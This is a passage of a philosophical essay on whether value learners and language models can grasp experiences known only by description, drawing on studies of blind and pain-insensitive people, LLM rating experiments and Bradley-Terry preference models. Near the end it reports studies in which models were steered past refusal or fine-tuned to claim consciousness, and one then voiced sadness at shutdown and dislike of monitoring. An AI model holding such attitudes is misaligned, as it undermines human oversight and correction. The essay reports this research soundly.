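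Testimony from people whom the experience has changed is also a problem. Paul's example is a vegetarian neighbour who becomes a vampire against her will and now says she loves it. Suppose the Mystery Closet works by making people grateful for whatever happens to them inside. Every customer would then sincerely recommend it, but their recommendations would give you much less reason to go in. Dougherty and his colleagues agree that it is hard to know how much weight to give to the preferences you would acquire, but they say this problem is separate from not knowing what the experience is like. The problems are separate, but the change in people's preferences makes their testimony about the experience harder to use.

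### Do values recombine?

In Paul's view, even if Mary could know that she would feel joy on seeing red, she wouldn't know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. Dougherty and his colleagues answer in a footnote that it should be clear to her that this experience would be good. They seem to assume that joy keeps its value whatever else comes with it. This is plausible for joy at a red tomato, but it isn't a safe general rule, since two good things may be bad together, as coffee and orange juice are for most people when mixed in one cup.

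An experience whose qualities lie between those of two others may not have a value between theirs, even in simple cases. Suppose you have tried tea without sugar, which you value at 2, and tea with four spoons, which you value at −4. You can probably imagine quite accurately how sweet it would be with two. Averaging the two values would give (2 − 4) / 2 = −1, but tea with two spoons might be your favourite, worth 6. A better way to estimate its value is to imagine drinking it and then see how much you like it.

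Imagining a combination of experiences from its parts can go wrong when the parts change each other. A woman who loves her demanding job and would love having a baby may find that, with both, she is too tired to enjoy either. If so, she will overestimate how much she would enjoy the combination if she adds up the pleasures she imagines from each separately. Other parents with demanding jobs can help her predict more accurately what her days would be like.

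In other cases the parts may stay the same while their combination has a value that we couldn't predict from them. G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Someone may feel the same delight at a rival's humiliation as at a friend's success, and many people would say the first delight is worth less, or is even bad. Rawlette would deny this, because she accepts that a torturer's pleasure in his work is as good in itself as a nurse's. On her view, someone who has correctly imagined how pleasant the whole experience is has nothing left to work out about its value in itself. On Moore's view, they still have to work out what the whole is worth, and a more accurate impression of the feeling might not help.

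A judge who relies on testimony can't just collect a report on each experience in a life and add up the values, because the experiences affect one another. A hundred different experiences form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even ignoring their order and who has them. People can report on only some of these combinations. For the rest, the judge has to predict how the experiences will interact, and an advisor who can imagine a whole combination and respond to it may do better than one who knows only what people said about the parts.

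## How well can people and language models judge experiences they know only by description?

People born blind hear about colour all their lives, and people born unable to feel pain hear about pain. Like Mary in her room, they have to rely on descriptions, but they have far less information than she had. Psychologists have tested how well both groups judge the experiences they lack. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to language models, which are AI systems trained mainly to predict text.

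Some of these tests measure whether someone knows how similar the experiences in a range are to one another, for example that orange looks more like red than like green. Others measure whether someone can predict ratings, such as how painful most people would say a wasp sting is on a scale from 1 to 10. A person might do well on both kinds of test and still be unable to imagine the experience, so neither kind shows that the person knows what it is like.

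### Rating pains one has never felt

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition that had largely deprived them of ordinary bodily pain since birth. Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, gives some details of the design. The twelve patients did not grimace or pull away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius to their skin. They and a larger control group then judged other people's pain in three ways:

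- They rated imaginary situations from 1 to 10, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the controls'.
- They judged from facial expressions whether people were in pain. Again the two groups gave very similar answers.
- They rated the pain of people in video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar, with no visible or audible reaction to the pain. The patients gave significantly lower ratings, disagreed more with one another, and had weaker emotional reactions to the clips.

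The patients did worse only when nobody had told or shown them how much the injury hurt. Anyone who grew up among people who feel pain will have heard that a dentist's drill hurts more than a mosquito bite, and even someone who has never felt pain can take a grimace as evidence of it. But few people have heard how much it hurts to fall from a horizontal bar in that particular way, so the patients had to work it out, while the controls could presumably extrapolate from their own falls.

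The study compared the patients' pain ratings with other viewers' ratings, not with what the gymnast felt, so it doesn't show that the patients underestimated the pain. People who feel pain may also misjudge it from a video. The patients were still plausibly less accurate, since the controls had relevant experience and agreed with each other more.

Among the patients, but not the controls, those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people don't need normal experience of pain to recognize it in others and feel for them, and that a sufficiently empathic observer can fully acknowledge suffering despite their own insensitivity. This is encouraging, but a correlation among twelve people is weak evidence. A very sympathetic patient might also rate every accident highly without being better at telling worse ones from milder ones.

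*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a follow-up in which Danziger and two other colleagues scanned the brains of thirteen patients who cannot feel pain and thirteen controls while they looked at images of bodily injuries and of faces in pain. In both groups the images triggered activity in the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with pain. Activity in these regions had seemed to support a popular theory that people understand others' pain by simulating it with their own pain circuits. The patients had no experience of pain to simulate, so Danziger's team suggested that the regions respond to the emotional significance of what people see. These regions are also active in grief and social exclusion, and the patients may have drawn on such feelings.

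Stronger activity in these regions went with greater bodily arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions near the midline of the brain that people use to take another person's perspective, but only in the patients. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* quotes pain researcher Marco Loggia, who wonders whether the same regions help people empathize with a dog that has hurt its tail, or help men empathize with menstrual pain.

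Unlike Vulcans, the patients have felt bad in other ways. A patient who has grieved may know something close to the felt dislike that Kahane thinks pain needs in order to be bad, and lack only the sensation of pain. The scans are consistent with this but don't establish it. Activity in a region that responds to pain, grief and exclusion doesn't show which of them a person is imagining, or whether they are imagining anything.

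### What blind people know about colour

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but might suppose that yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested a more careful version of this idea. They gave cards with the names of 30 animals to 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, who sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers scored each pair of animals 1 if a person put them in the same pile and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores within each group. This let them measure how closely two sets of piles matched, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

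| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily sighted people put the feature into words (higher is easier) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Blind group compared with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average sighted person compared with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average blind person compared with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The blind participants agreed with the sighted most about shape and least about colour. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people usually needed only a word or two to label a colour pile, while their labels for the shape piles were long and vague.

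Kim and her colleagues think that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. In another task, participants chose which of three animals had the most different shape. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. Inference sometimes gave a better answer than vision. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted people said skin. But an animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

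Locke had suggested a different explanation, which Kim and her colleagues concede they can't fully rule out. A blind person has felt round things, so the word "round" reminds them of an experience, but "white" can only remind them of other words. This would make shape easier to learn from descriptions than colour. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) analysed large collections of text in their reply to the study, *Sighted people's language is not helpful*. They doubt that sighted people's language helps blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If they are right, the blind participants may have done badly on colour because they had poor testimony, not because testimony can't convey such facts.

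Later work from the same group supports the idea that blind people understand a good deal about colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of 54 objects. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, only half of the 20 blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, but not two books.

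They also made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that its people use for power. They couldn't have been remembering what anyone had said about the gem. *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, a Neuroscience News account of the same work, reports that sighted people said polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind people said they are black to absorb heat. The blind people who said this were wrong about the colour, but absorbing heat is a sensible explanation for why a bear would be black.

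If feelings are like colours in this respect, someone who has never been bereaved might learn from others why grief comes and what relieves it, but get particular facts wrong, such as how long it normally lasts. So an advisor who can explain a person's feelings plausibly may still be wrong about what those feelings are.

These studies mostly test what people know about coloured things. Knowing how the colours themselves are related is closer to what Lee credited to Professor Gray, who can't imagine scarlet but knows what it resembles. Kim and her colleagues cite earlier studies in which blind adults knew that red and orange are similar and that both differ from blue and green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people did, though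 less strongly.

Lee would say that knowing these relations gives blind people an inexact grasp of what colour experiences are like. The experiments can't show whether he is right, because those who disagree with him predict the same answers.

### What language models recover from text

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues introduce *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) with a story about an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have died out, leaving only a huge archive of text. They ask how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world the visitors could reconstruct from it. These visitors would be worse off than Feigl's Martian, who could watch the people it studied.

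The researchers gave three OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) pairs of stimuli described in words or numbers. Colours, for instance, were given as the six-character codes that web designers use. After three examples of human ratings, the model rated the similarity of each pair numerically. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with human data. The best correlations were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colours, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for tastes and 0.42 for the timbres of musical instruments. The 0.57 for consonants is better than it looks, because the human ratings were noisy. When the researchers split the human raters into halves, the two halves' ratings of consonants correlated at only 0.46.

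For tastes and loudness, the human data recorded which stimuli people mistook for each other, and the researchers turned these mistakes into similarities. If p(x,y) is the probability that people take x for y, the similarity of x and y is

√[ p(x,y) × p(y,x) / ( p(x,x) × p(y,y) ) ].

Suppose tasters correctly identify sugar 60% of the time and sweetener 70% of the time. They mistake sugar for sweetener 30% of the time and sweetener for sugar 20% of the time. The similarity is √((0.3 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.7)), or about 0.38. A model that predicted such numbers perfectly could identify which tastes people find hard to tell apart, but not necessarily which ones they enjoy.

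The researchers then used the similarity ratings to map the stimuli, placing more similar ones closer together. GPT-4's ratings of colours produced the familiar colour wheel. GPT-3's ratings of tones produced a spiral that turns once per octave, which fits the tendency of Western listeners to hear notes an octave apart as alike. These results show that text contains a good deal of the structure of colour and pitch.

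But such a map is fixed only by the distances between its points, and those stay the same if you turn a colour wheel or flip it over. So to place the look of red on the wheel, you must already know how at least some of the colours look. Mary could draw and label the wheel in her room, but only someone who had seen several of the colours could use it to work out roughly how the others look.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested ratings instead of structure in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, the preprint of a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales, using the same instructions given to human raters. Some scales concern emotion or how easy a thing is to picture. Others concern how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions of body parts such as the hands or legs.

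GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to people on valence, which is how good or bad the thing named by a word is. Both models' ratings correlated above 0.90 with the average human rating. On the sensory and bodily scales, the median correlation was only 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. On the foot and leg scale, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.58.

Valence is what the models predict best, but this is only weak evidence that they can judge how good experiences are. Rating the word "migraine" as very bad requires little more than knowing how people talk about migraines. The correlations also compare only the order of the ratings. If people's considered view was that a paper cut, a broken leg and a year of torture were bad to degrees 1, 10 and 10,000, and a model gave 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect. An advisor choosing between risks of these harms needs to know how much worse each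 is than the last, which this test doesn't measure.

The sensory scales also measure less than they may seem to. Someone born deaf could correctly rate how far people experience "thunder" through hearing, because the question is about which sense is involved.

It is unclear how much training on images as well as text helps a model. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. For example, the correlation with people's ratings of how easy a thing is to picture rose from 0.26 to 0.91. They attribute the improvement to GPT-4's training on images. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch, taste and consonants as on colours, and they attribute this to its richer training on text. Both groups compared models that differ in many ways their maker has not published, so neither explanation is secure.

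These models are now several generations old, and Marjieh and colleagues describe what they recovered as a lower bound on the information about perception that language contains. A low score in 2023 is therefore poor evidence that text lacks such information. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that larger models came closer to human ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense, but even the closest differed more from the human raters than the raters did from one another. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes two experiments on 21 models, including frontier ones. In experiments of this kind, people list the properties that come to mind for a word, and for abstract words such as "freedom" they mention many bodily, social and emotional ones. The researchers found a large and consistent gap between the models and people.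 They also found some features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to the senses, inner states and social life, so a model may represent such information and still not use it as people do.

### Blind people and a model on the same test

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked people born blind, sighted people and a version of GPT-4 (which they describe as trained only on text) to guess how many colours each of 60 man-made objects has. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, but having many colours is useful for only one object in each pair.

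The 19 blind participants' guesses correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, against 0.72 for 19 other sighted people. GPT-4's guesses correlated with both blind and sighted people's at 0.50. Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from being colourful. The researchers also compared how much more colourful each person, or GPT-4, rated the fairy tale book than the manual, and likewise for the other pairs. On this finer measure, the blind participants agreed with the sighted (0.51) and with GPT-4 (0.60), but GPT-4 did not agree significantly with the sighted (0.23).

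Explaining their guesses, a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention, and a sighted one said that the books they owned were colourful. GPT-4 explained its guess about manuals with a sentence beginning "Most I've seen", although by the researchers' description it had never seen one. A sighted person would write the same sentence, so it is no evidence of how the model arrived at its guess. The same caution applies when a model describes a pain or a pleasure in the first person.

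*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general explanation of such successes. People connect words to the world through their senses, actions and dealings with one another, and their writing records the results. A model trained on this writing "exploits this grounding without possessing it". It will do well where people have written a lot that is accurate and consistent, and less well elsewhere.

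This seems right about where the information comes from, but it doesn't show that the models lack knowledge. Blind people also depend on sighted people to learn that school buses are yellow, and they still know it. The explanation is more useful for predicting where models will fail, because what people write down is not a fair sample of what they experience. Hauptman and colleagues cite evidence that people name unusual colours more often than ordinary ones, as when they mention that a banana is green, and that this misleads some smaller language models. Diaries and messages may similarly mention pain and excitement more often than ordinary contentment.

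### What a perfect score would leave open

Suppose a future model answers every question of these kinds correctly, for every human experience. Mary could do the same without leaving her room, because she knows what everyone would say about red and how similar they would find it to every other colour. Philosophers who disagree about what she lacks all accept that she knows these things, so the model's success would give none of them a reason to change their mind.

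Someone who thinks that Mary lacked a fact, or a new way of thinking about one, can say that the model has only nonphenomenal beliefs, like Marianna's belief that the sky looks blue to people. Lewis could say that predicting other people's ratings is not one of the abilities that matter. On Conee's view the score is irrelevant, since acquaintance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. For example, a newborn baby in pain is presumably acquainted with pain but would fail every test in this section.

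One could try to test the abilities directly, for example by asking Mary to pick out the red slide from an unlabelled set as she leaves her room. The same test wouldn't work on a model without some independent reason to think that the model has experiences. Many models can already label a red square in an image, but people with blindsight can identify objects that they don't consciously see, so a correct label isn't evidence that the model recognizes an experience.

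Failure would be just as hard to interpret. The patients who couldn't feel pain gave low ratings to the gymnast's fall, and each account can explain this. Perhaps they didn't know the fact that such falls feel a certain way. Perhaps they couldn't predict how much the fall would hurt by imagining it from the inside, as Lewis thought people do with Vegemite ice cream. Or perhaps they had no memory to compare it with because they had never been acquainted with a similar pain. They may also have lacked information that could be put into words, such as how gymnasts rate their falls.

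## What would a machine that learns values from third-person data miss?

A value learner is a system that estimates what is good for people, or what they value, from data about them. It is in much the same position as Anna, who had to find out how Ben would respond to durian but didn't have to respond to it herself. Unlike Anna, who had complete data, an actual value learner has only the choices and reports that somebody recorded. It may therefore have two gaps, which are easy to confuse. It may lack data that nobody has collected, and it may lack knowledge of what the experiences are like, which perhaps no data could provide.

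### From choices to scores

Many value learners start from records of which of two things people preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse such records, gives every option a score. If life A has score a and life B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. As a rises above b, it gets closer to 1.

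Suppose 100 people have somehow lived both lives, and 70 of them prefer A. The learner can fit the scores like this:

1. Set both scores to 0. The model then predicts that 50 of the 100 people will prefer A.
2. Compare the prediction with the data. It is 20 people too low.
3. Raise a and lower b slightly, and work out the new prediction.
4. Repeat until the model predicts 70.

At that point e^(a − b) equals 70/30, so a − b is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. This difference makes the observed choices most probable.

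*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) explains that the model fixes the scores only up to a constant added to all of them, so only the difference between scores has any meaning. Scores of 100.85 and 100 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 0.85 and 0. The learner can therefore conclude that A is preferred to B but not that either life is worth living. To find that out, it would need comparisons with something we already take to be neutral, such as a dreamless sleep.

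The model can also predict comparisons nobody has made. If 70% of the people who have lived both B and D prefer B, the difference between A and D is about 1.69, and the model predicts that 84% of people would prefer A to D. This assumes that one scale underlies all the choices, which could easily be false if people choose A over B for its friendships and B over D for its music.

If no judge has compared a life C with any other, every value of c fits the data equally well, so the data can't show where C ranks. Even if a million people compare C with a similar life E, their judgments won't rank C against A if nobody compares C or E with A or B. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) says that "no amount of data" will rank items across such separate groups.

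The fit also fails when everybody agrees. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), there is no unique best set of scores if some group of options has never been preferred to the rest. Suppose all 100 people who have lived through both a year of torture and an ordinary year prefer the ordinary year. The model gives this result a probability of about 51% if the scores differ by 5, and over 99% if they differ by 10. A bigger difference always fits better, so the data show that torture is worse but not how much worse. These comparisons are therefore least informative about the worst things that can happen to people. Choices between risks would help, such as whether somebody would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of the torture to avoid a broken leg.

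Engineers usually want a score for everything, so they add assumptions. They may assume that scores stay close to zero unless the data indicate otherwise, or they may train the learner to compute scores from descriptions, so that C scores about the same as lives described in similar words. The learner will then give C a score that looks just like the others but is a guess, and the guess will be bad if C feels very different from the lives whose descriptions resemble its own.

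### What would the experience add to the 0.85?

The gap in the data about C closes once enough people have lived both C and another life and say which they prefer. The learner doesn't have to feel anything for this to happen. It already has such comparisons for A and B, though it may have no idea what either life is like. Someone who has lived only C, by contrast, knows what C is like but has nothing to compare it with.

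Suppose the learner could live both A and B, and it preferred A. As evidence of what people prefer, its preference would count as one more judge's. Then 71 of 101 judges would prefer A, and the difference in scores would rise from 0.85 to ln(71/30), or 0.86. The learner's preference would deserve even this much weight only if the learner were like the people it was advising.

Experience could still be useful in other ways, such as interpreting the number. Perhaps the 70 people preferred A only slightly, while the 30 who preferred B found A unbearable. The difference would still be 0.85, because the model counts only how many people prefer each option, not how strongly. An advisor who had experienced the unbearable part of A might hesitate to recommend it. But the learner could also ask the 30 people how bad A was. And an advisor who remembered A vividly would still have to judge whether the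 suffering of the 30 outweighs the mild satisfaction of the 70.

Experience might also reveal that the preferences are a poor guide to how the lives felt. People may prefer A because they are proud to have got through it, although they enjoyed B more at the time. Again, the learner could find this out by asking people how they felt while living each life. Experience would probably help most with C, because someone who had lived A and B might be able to imagine C from them, as Cath's ambulance officer could imagine parts of war. This advantage would disappear once enough people had reported on C.

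In all these cases, the learner benefits from phenomenal knowledge that the judges have, so it matters that the 100 people lived both lives, as Mill required. In practice, value learners often rely on people who haven't. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method of adjusting a language model to produce the outputs that human raters prefer. If childless raters choose between two descriptions of parenthood, the resulting score reflects what childless people expect parenthood to be like. More ratings from childless people would make the score more precise but no better informed.

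### Could a fact about value be missing?

If the data are complete and all the judges are competent, whether the learner still lacks an evaluative fact depends on which account of phenomenal knowledge is right and on what makes a life good. Besides hedonism and full-information accounts, the main theories of what makes a life good are objective-list theories, which hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

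| What makes a life good | What phenomenal knowledge is | What the learner lacks | Is that an evaluative fact? | Could reports supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | A fact | The fact of how pleasure feels | Yes, if goodness is that feeling; otherwise no | No, but they can say how strong a pleasure was and how long it lasted |
| Hedonism | An ability | The ability to imagine and recognize pleasures | No | Not to a learner with no similar experiences |
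| Hedonism | Acquaintance | Direct awareness of pleasure | No, though it has never been aware of the thing that is good | No |
| Full-information account | A fact | The fact of how each option feels | No, because the evaluative fact is what the informed person would want | Not the feeling, but they can say what people want once they know it |
| Full-information account | An ability | The ability to imagine the options, which only the informed person needs | No | Not the ability, but they can say what people with it want |
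| Full-information account | Acquaintance | Direct awareness of the options, which only the informed person needs | No | Not the awareness, but they can say what people with it want |
| Objective-list theory | A fact | The fact of how it feels to have the goods on the list | No, unless pleasure is on the list and its goodness is how it feels | Not the feeling, but they can say which goods a life contains |
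| Objective-list theory | An ability | The ability to imagine having the goods | No | Not the ability, but they can say which goods a life contains |
| Objective-list theory | Acquaintance | Direct awareness of having the goods | No, even if such awareness is itself on the list | Not the awareness, but they can say who has it |

The first row is the clearest case of a missing evaluative fact, but it holds only if phenomenal knowledge is knowledge of a fact and, as Rawlette believes, being good is nothing more than feeling a certain way. Even this case is weaker if, as some physicalists think, Mary gains only a new concept for a fact she already knew, because the machine would then already have the fact in scientific terms.

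The last row isn't another exception. If being aware of beautiful things is itself good for people, a learner without experiences can know that people have this good even though it can't have it, just as someone with no friends can know that friendship is good.

Complete data don't show which part of the table applies. Our 100 judges would produce a difference of 0.85 whether hedonism or an objective-list theory was true. If hedonism is true, their preferences are evidence of which life was more pleasant. On a full-information account, those preferences come close to being what matters, and on an objective-list theory they may be irrelevant. Researchers seldom address this. Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers and 576 later ones that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with aligning AI with human values. They found that most of these didn't define values and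 used preferences as a substitute. They chose papers partly by citation count, so the sample shows what is influential more than what is typical. Still, it suggests that many value learners are built on a theory of value that nobody has argued for.

### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI that learns values should aim to act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", had matured further together and were closer to the people we would like to be. The AI would act where the idealized wishes of many people agree, and one of its first tasks would be to check whether those idealized people would want a different procedure. crazy88 and the co-author had this proposal in mind when they discussed Sobel.

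In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should see that in an important sense he wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating his wish here takes only an ordinary fact about the boxes.

Suppose instead that box B contains a durian, and Fred would love the taste but has never tried it. Whether he "wants" box B now depends on whether "knew more" includes knowing what things are like. Yudkowsky explains the phrase with the diamond example, which leaves this open. If it does, the extrapolated Fred must know how durian tastes, but the machine, like Anna, may not have to. Yudkowsky imagines that it might work from "a complete readout of your brain-state", which is third-person data. The machine might predict Fred's response by running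 a detailed simulation of his brain as he eats. Some philosophers would say that the simulated Fred tastes durian, so the machine would contain an experience after all. Those who think that computation can't produce experience would disagree.

Yudkowsky also discussed the possibility that no machine can do this. If people make moral judgements with some power that silicon lacks, he wrote, the attempt will fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly" once the machine finds that it cannot predict those judgements. This is a good answer to the worry that predicting human judgements requires experience, but a weaker one to the worry that a machine could predict them perfectly and still miss something. Feigl's Martian predicted everything the mourners said, so it would pass this test.

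The test has another limitation, even if only prediction matters. We can check the machine's predictions against judgements that people actually make, but not against what Fred would want if he knew what thousands of different lives were like, because nobody has ever known that. A machine might predict real people's judgements very well and still be wrong about Fred's extrapolated ones, and the error might appear late or go unnoticed.

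Yudkowsky named several ways extrapolation can go wrong. An extrapolated wish has "spread" if it is unpredictable, for example because it depends on the order in which the idealized Fred sampled his lives. It has "muddle" if it is inconsistent, like the wish of someone who wants a banana only when he doesn't have one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Sobel's and Rosati's objections amount to saying that an advisor who has lived every life would produce a great deal of all three. Yudkowsky's response was that when such a system becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. The same policy seems right for life C, though a learner that gives a number to every life would need some way to tell which numbers were guesses.

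He also wanted to weigh preferences by strength, so that a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In the example of A and B, the 30 people who found A unbearable might then prevail over the 70. This seems fairer than counting each person equally, but it makes the problem harder, since the learner must compare how strongly different people feel.

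### What a chatbot can infer about a person's values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested a modest version of this task. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month in 2025 and then took part in a two-hour interview. They also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature. Each item describes a person, and participants rate how much that person is like them from 1 to 6. A language model answered the same questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using only the chats.

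The model's answers were within one point of the participants' own 63.6% of the time and identical 30.1% of the time. But two people choosing numbers from 1 to 6 at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, and people who favour the same part of the scale would agree more often than that. The model's ratings correlated moderately with the participants' own (about 0.58). When participants saw two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 75% thought the one from their own questionnaire represented them better.

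The individual errors are more revealing than the averages. One participant rated himself 5 on caring about his country's security, but the model gave him 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, treating missing data as evidence that he didn't care. This case is like life C, since the chats didn't settle the answer and the model gave one anyway. The model's fluent explanation for the low rating also made him wonder whether his own answer was wrong. Another participant rated himself 5 on wanting to be wealthy, but the model gave him 2, citing, among other things, a cheap but good kebab he ate for lunch.

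One mistake looks more like a failure to understand an experience. A woman had described herself as embarrassed to exist, and the model inferred that avoiding shame in front of others was extremely important to her. She rated it 3 out of 6, explaining that she didn't much care what others thought of her. The model seems to have confused feeling ashamed of oneself with fearing public humiliation. A person who had felt both might not have made this mistake. But she could explain the difference in a sentence, so one more question would probably have corrected it.

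In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report that by the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and 7 thought that it can have them. They illustrate the distinction with a thermometer, which can measure how warm a room is without feeling warm. The comparison suits a value learner well, except that we can calibrate a thermometer against other thermometers. The researchers could check the model's account of a person's values only against that person's own answers, and some participants changed their minds about their answers after reading the model's explanations.

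### Models that say they are conscious

If people's values depend on having experiences, a language model might state more humanlike values once it claims to have experiences too. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this in three small models with publicly available weights, which developers had trained to be safe and, among other things, not to claim to have a mind. In one condition, the researchers removed the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In another, while the model was answering, they added the pattern that goes with agreeing that it is conscious.

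The models' ratings of their own minds, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 2.17 to 4.77 in the first condition and to 7.04 in the second. The researchers then gave the models 95 questions about religion, moral values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Both changes brought the models' answers closer to people's, and adding the consciousness pattern had roughly 2.6 times the effect of the other change. On the question of life after death, where −1 is a firm no and 1 a firm yes, the unaltered models averaged −0.73, the altered models 0.53 and people 0.61.

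This doesn't show that experience, or even the appearance of it, makes the answers more human. The altered models also attributed far more mind to machines than people do. They rated technology at 6.82, while people rated it at 1.86, almost exactly as the unaltered models had. Perhaps the added pattern makes a model speak more like a believer in spirits and souls, or just agree more readily. The researchers say they are not concerned with whether the models are or could be conscious. The change in the models' stated values is as compatible with their only saying they are conscious as with their being conscious.

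In another experiment, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which normally denies having feelings, to say that it is conscious. It then expressed preferences that weren't in the training data. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, report that these included sadness about being shut down and a dislike of having its reasoning monitored. Chua and colleagues take no position on whether the model is conscious.

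Ishikawa and colleagues trained five small models on only 90 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", to answer as a human might. The original version of each model graded the trained version's answers. For comparison, they also trained the same models to give machine-like answers. The human-like versions were less easily swayed by a user's mistaken opinion, but they did worse on a test of truthfulness. The results imply that a small amount of training can change what a model says about its feelings, so such statements are weak evidence about whether it has any.

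### Does a value learner need experience?

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that an entity such as a machine could possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding without being conscious. On this view, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, and for moral concepts this includes using them in sophisticated ways, as people do. Semler cites several philosophers who disagree, including Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies" because she thinks they can't respond to reasons without sentience, and Raffaele Rodogno, who holds that one must experience moral emotions to understand that something is wrong.

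This dispute is about moral agents, which act for moral reasons and can be responsible for what they do. A value learner has less to do. It could estimate which of two lives people would prefer without understanding why anyone should care, so its estimates could be accurate even if Véliz and Rodogno are right. But Semler's argument wouldn't reassure someone who accepts the first row of the table, because a learner could use the word "good" flawlessly without knowing what it feels like for something to be good.

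Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also thinks a machine can learn values without feeling anything. He argues that values arose because living things must work to stay alive. Language models have no such need, so he thinks they cannot feel or suffer, though they do absorb human values from the text people write. He adds that people aren't aware of most of their values and so can't list them for a programmer. This is a reason to learn values from data, but values that people can't state may also be hard to find in what they write, so the learner may have to look for them in what people do.

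The best argument for requiring experience is that the Vulcan has difficulty judging how bad a pain is. The learner's scores for torture have no upper limit unless somebody adds an assumption or asks people about risks. If the assumption is bad, a learner without feelings has no experience of its own to check it against. But people are not very reliable here either, since few have experienced torture and those who have may not remember it accurately.

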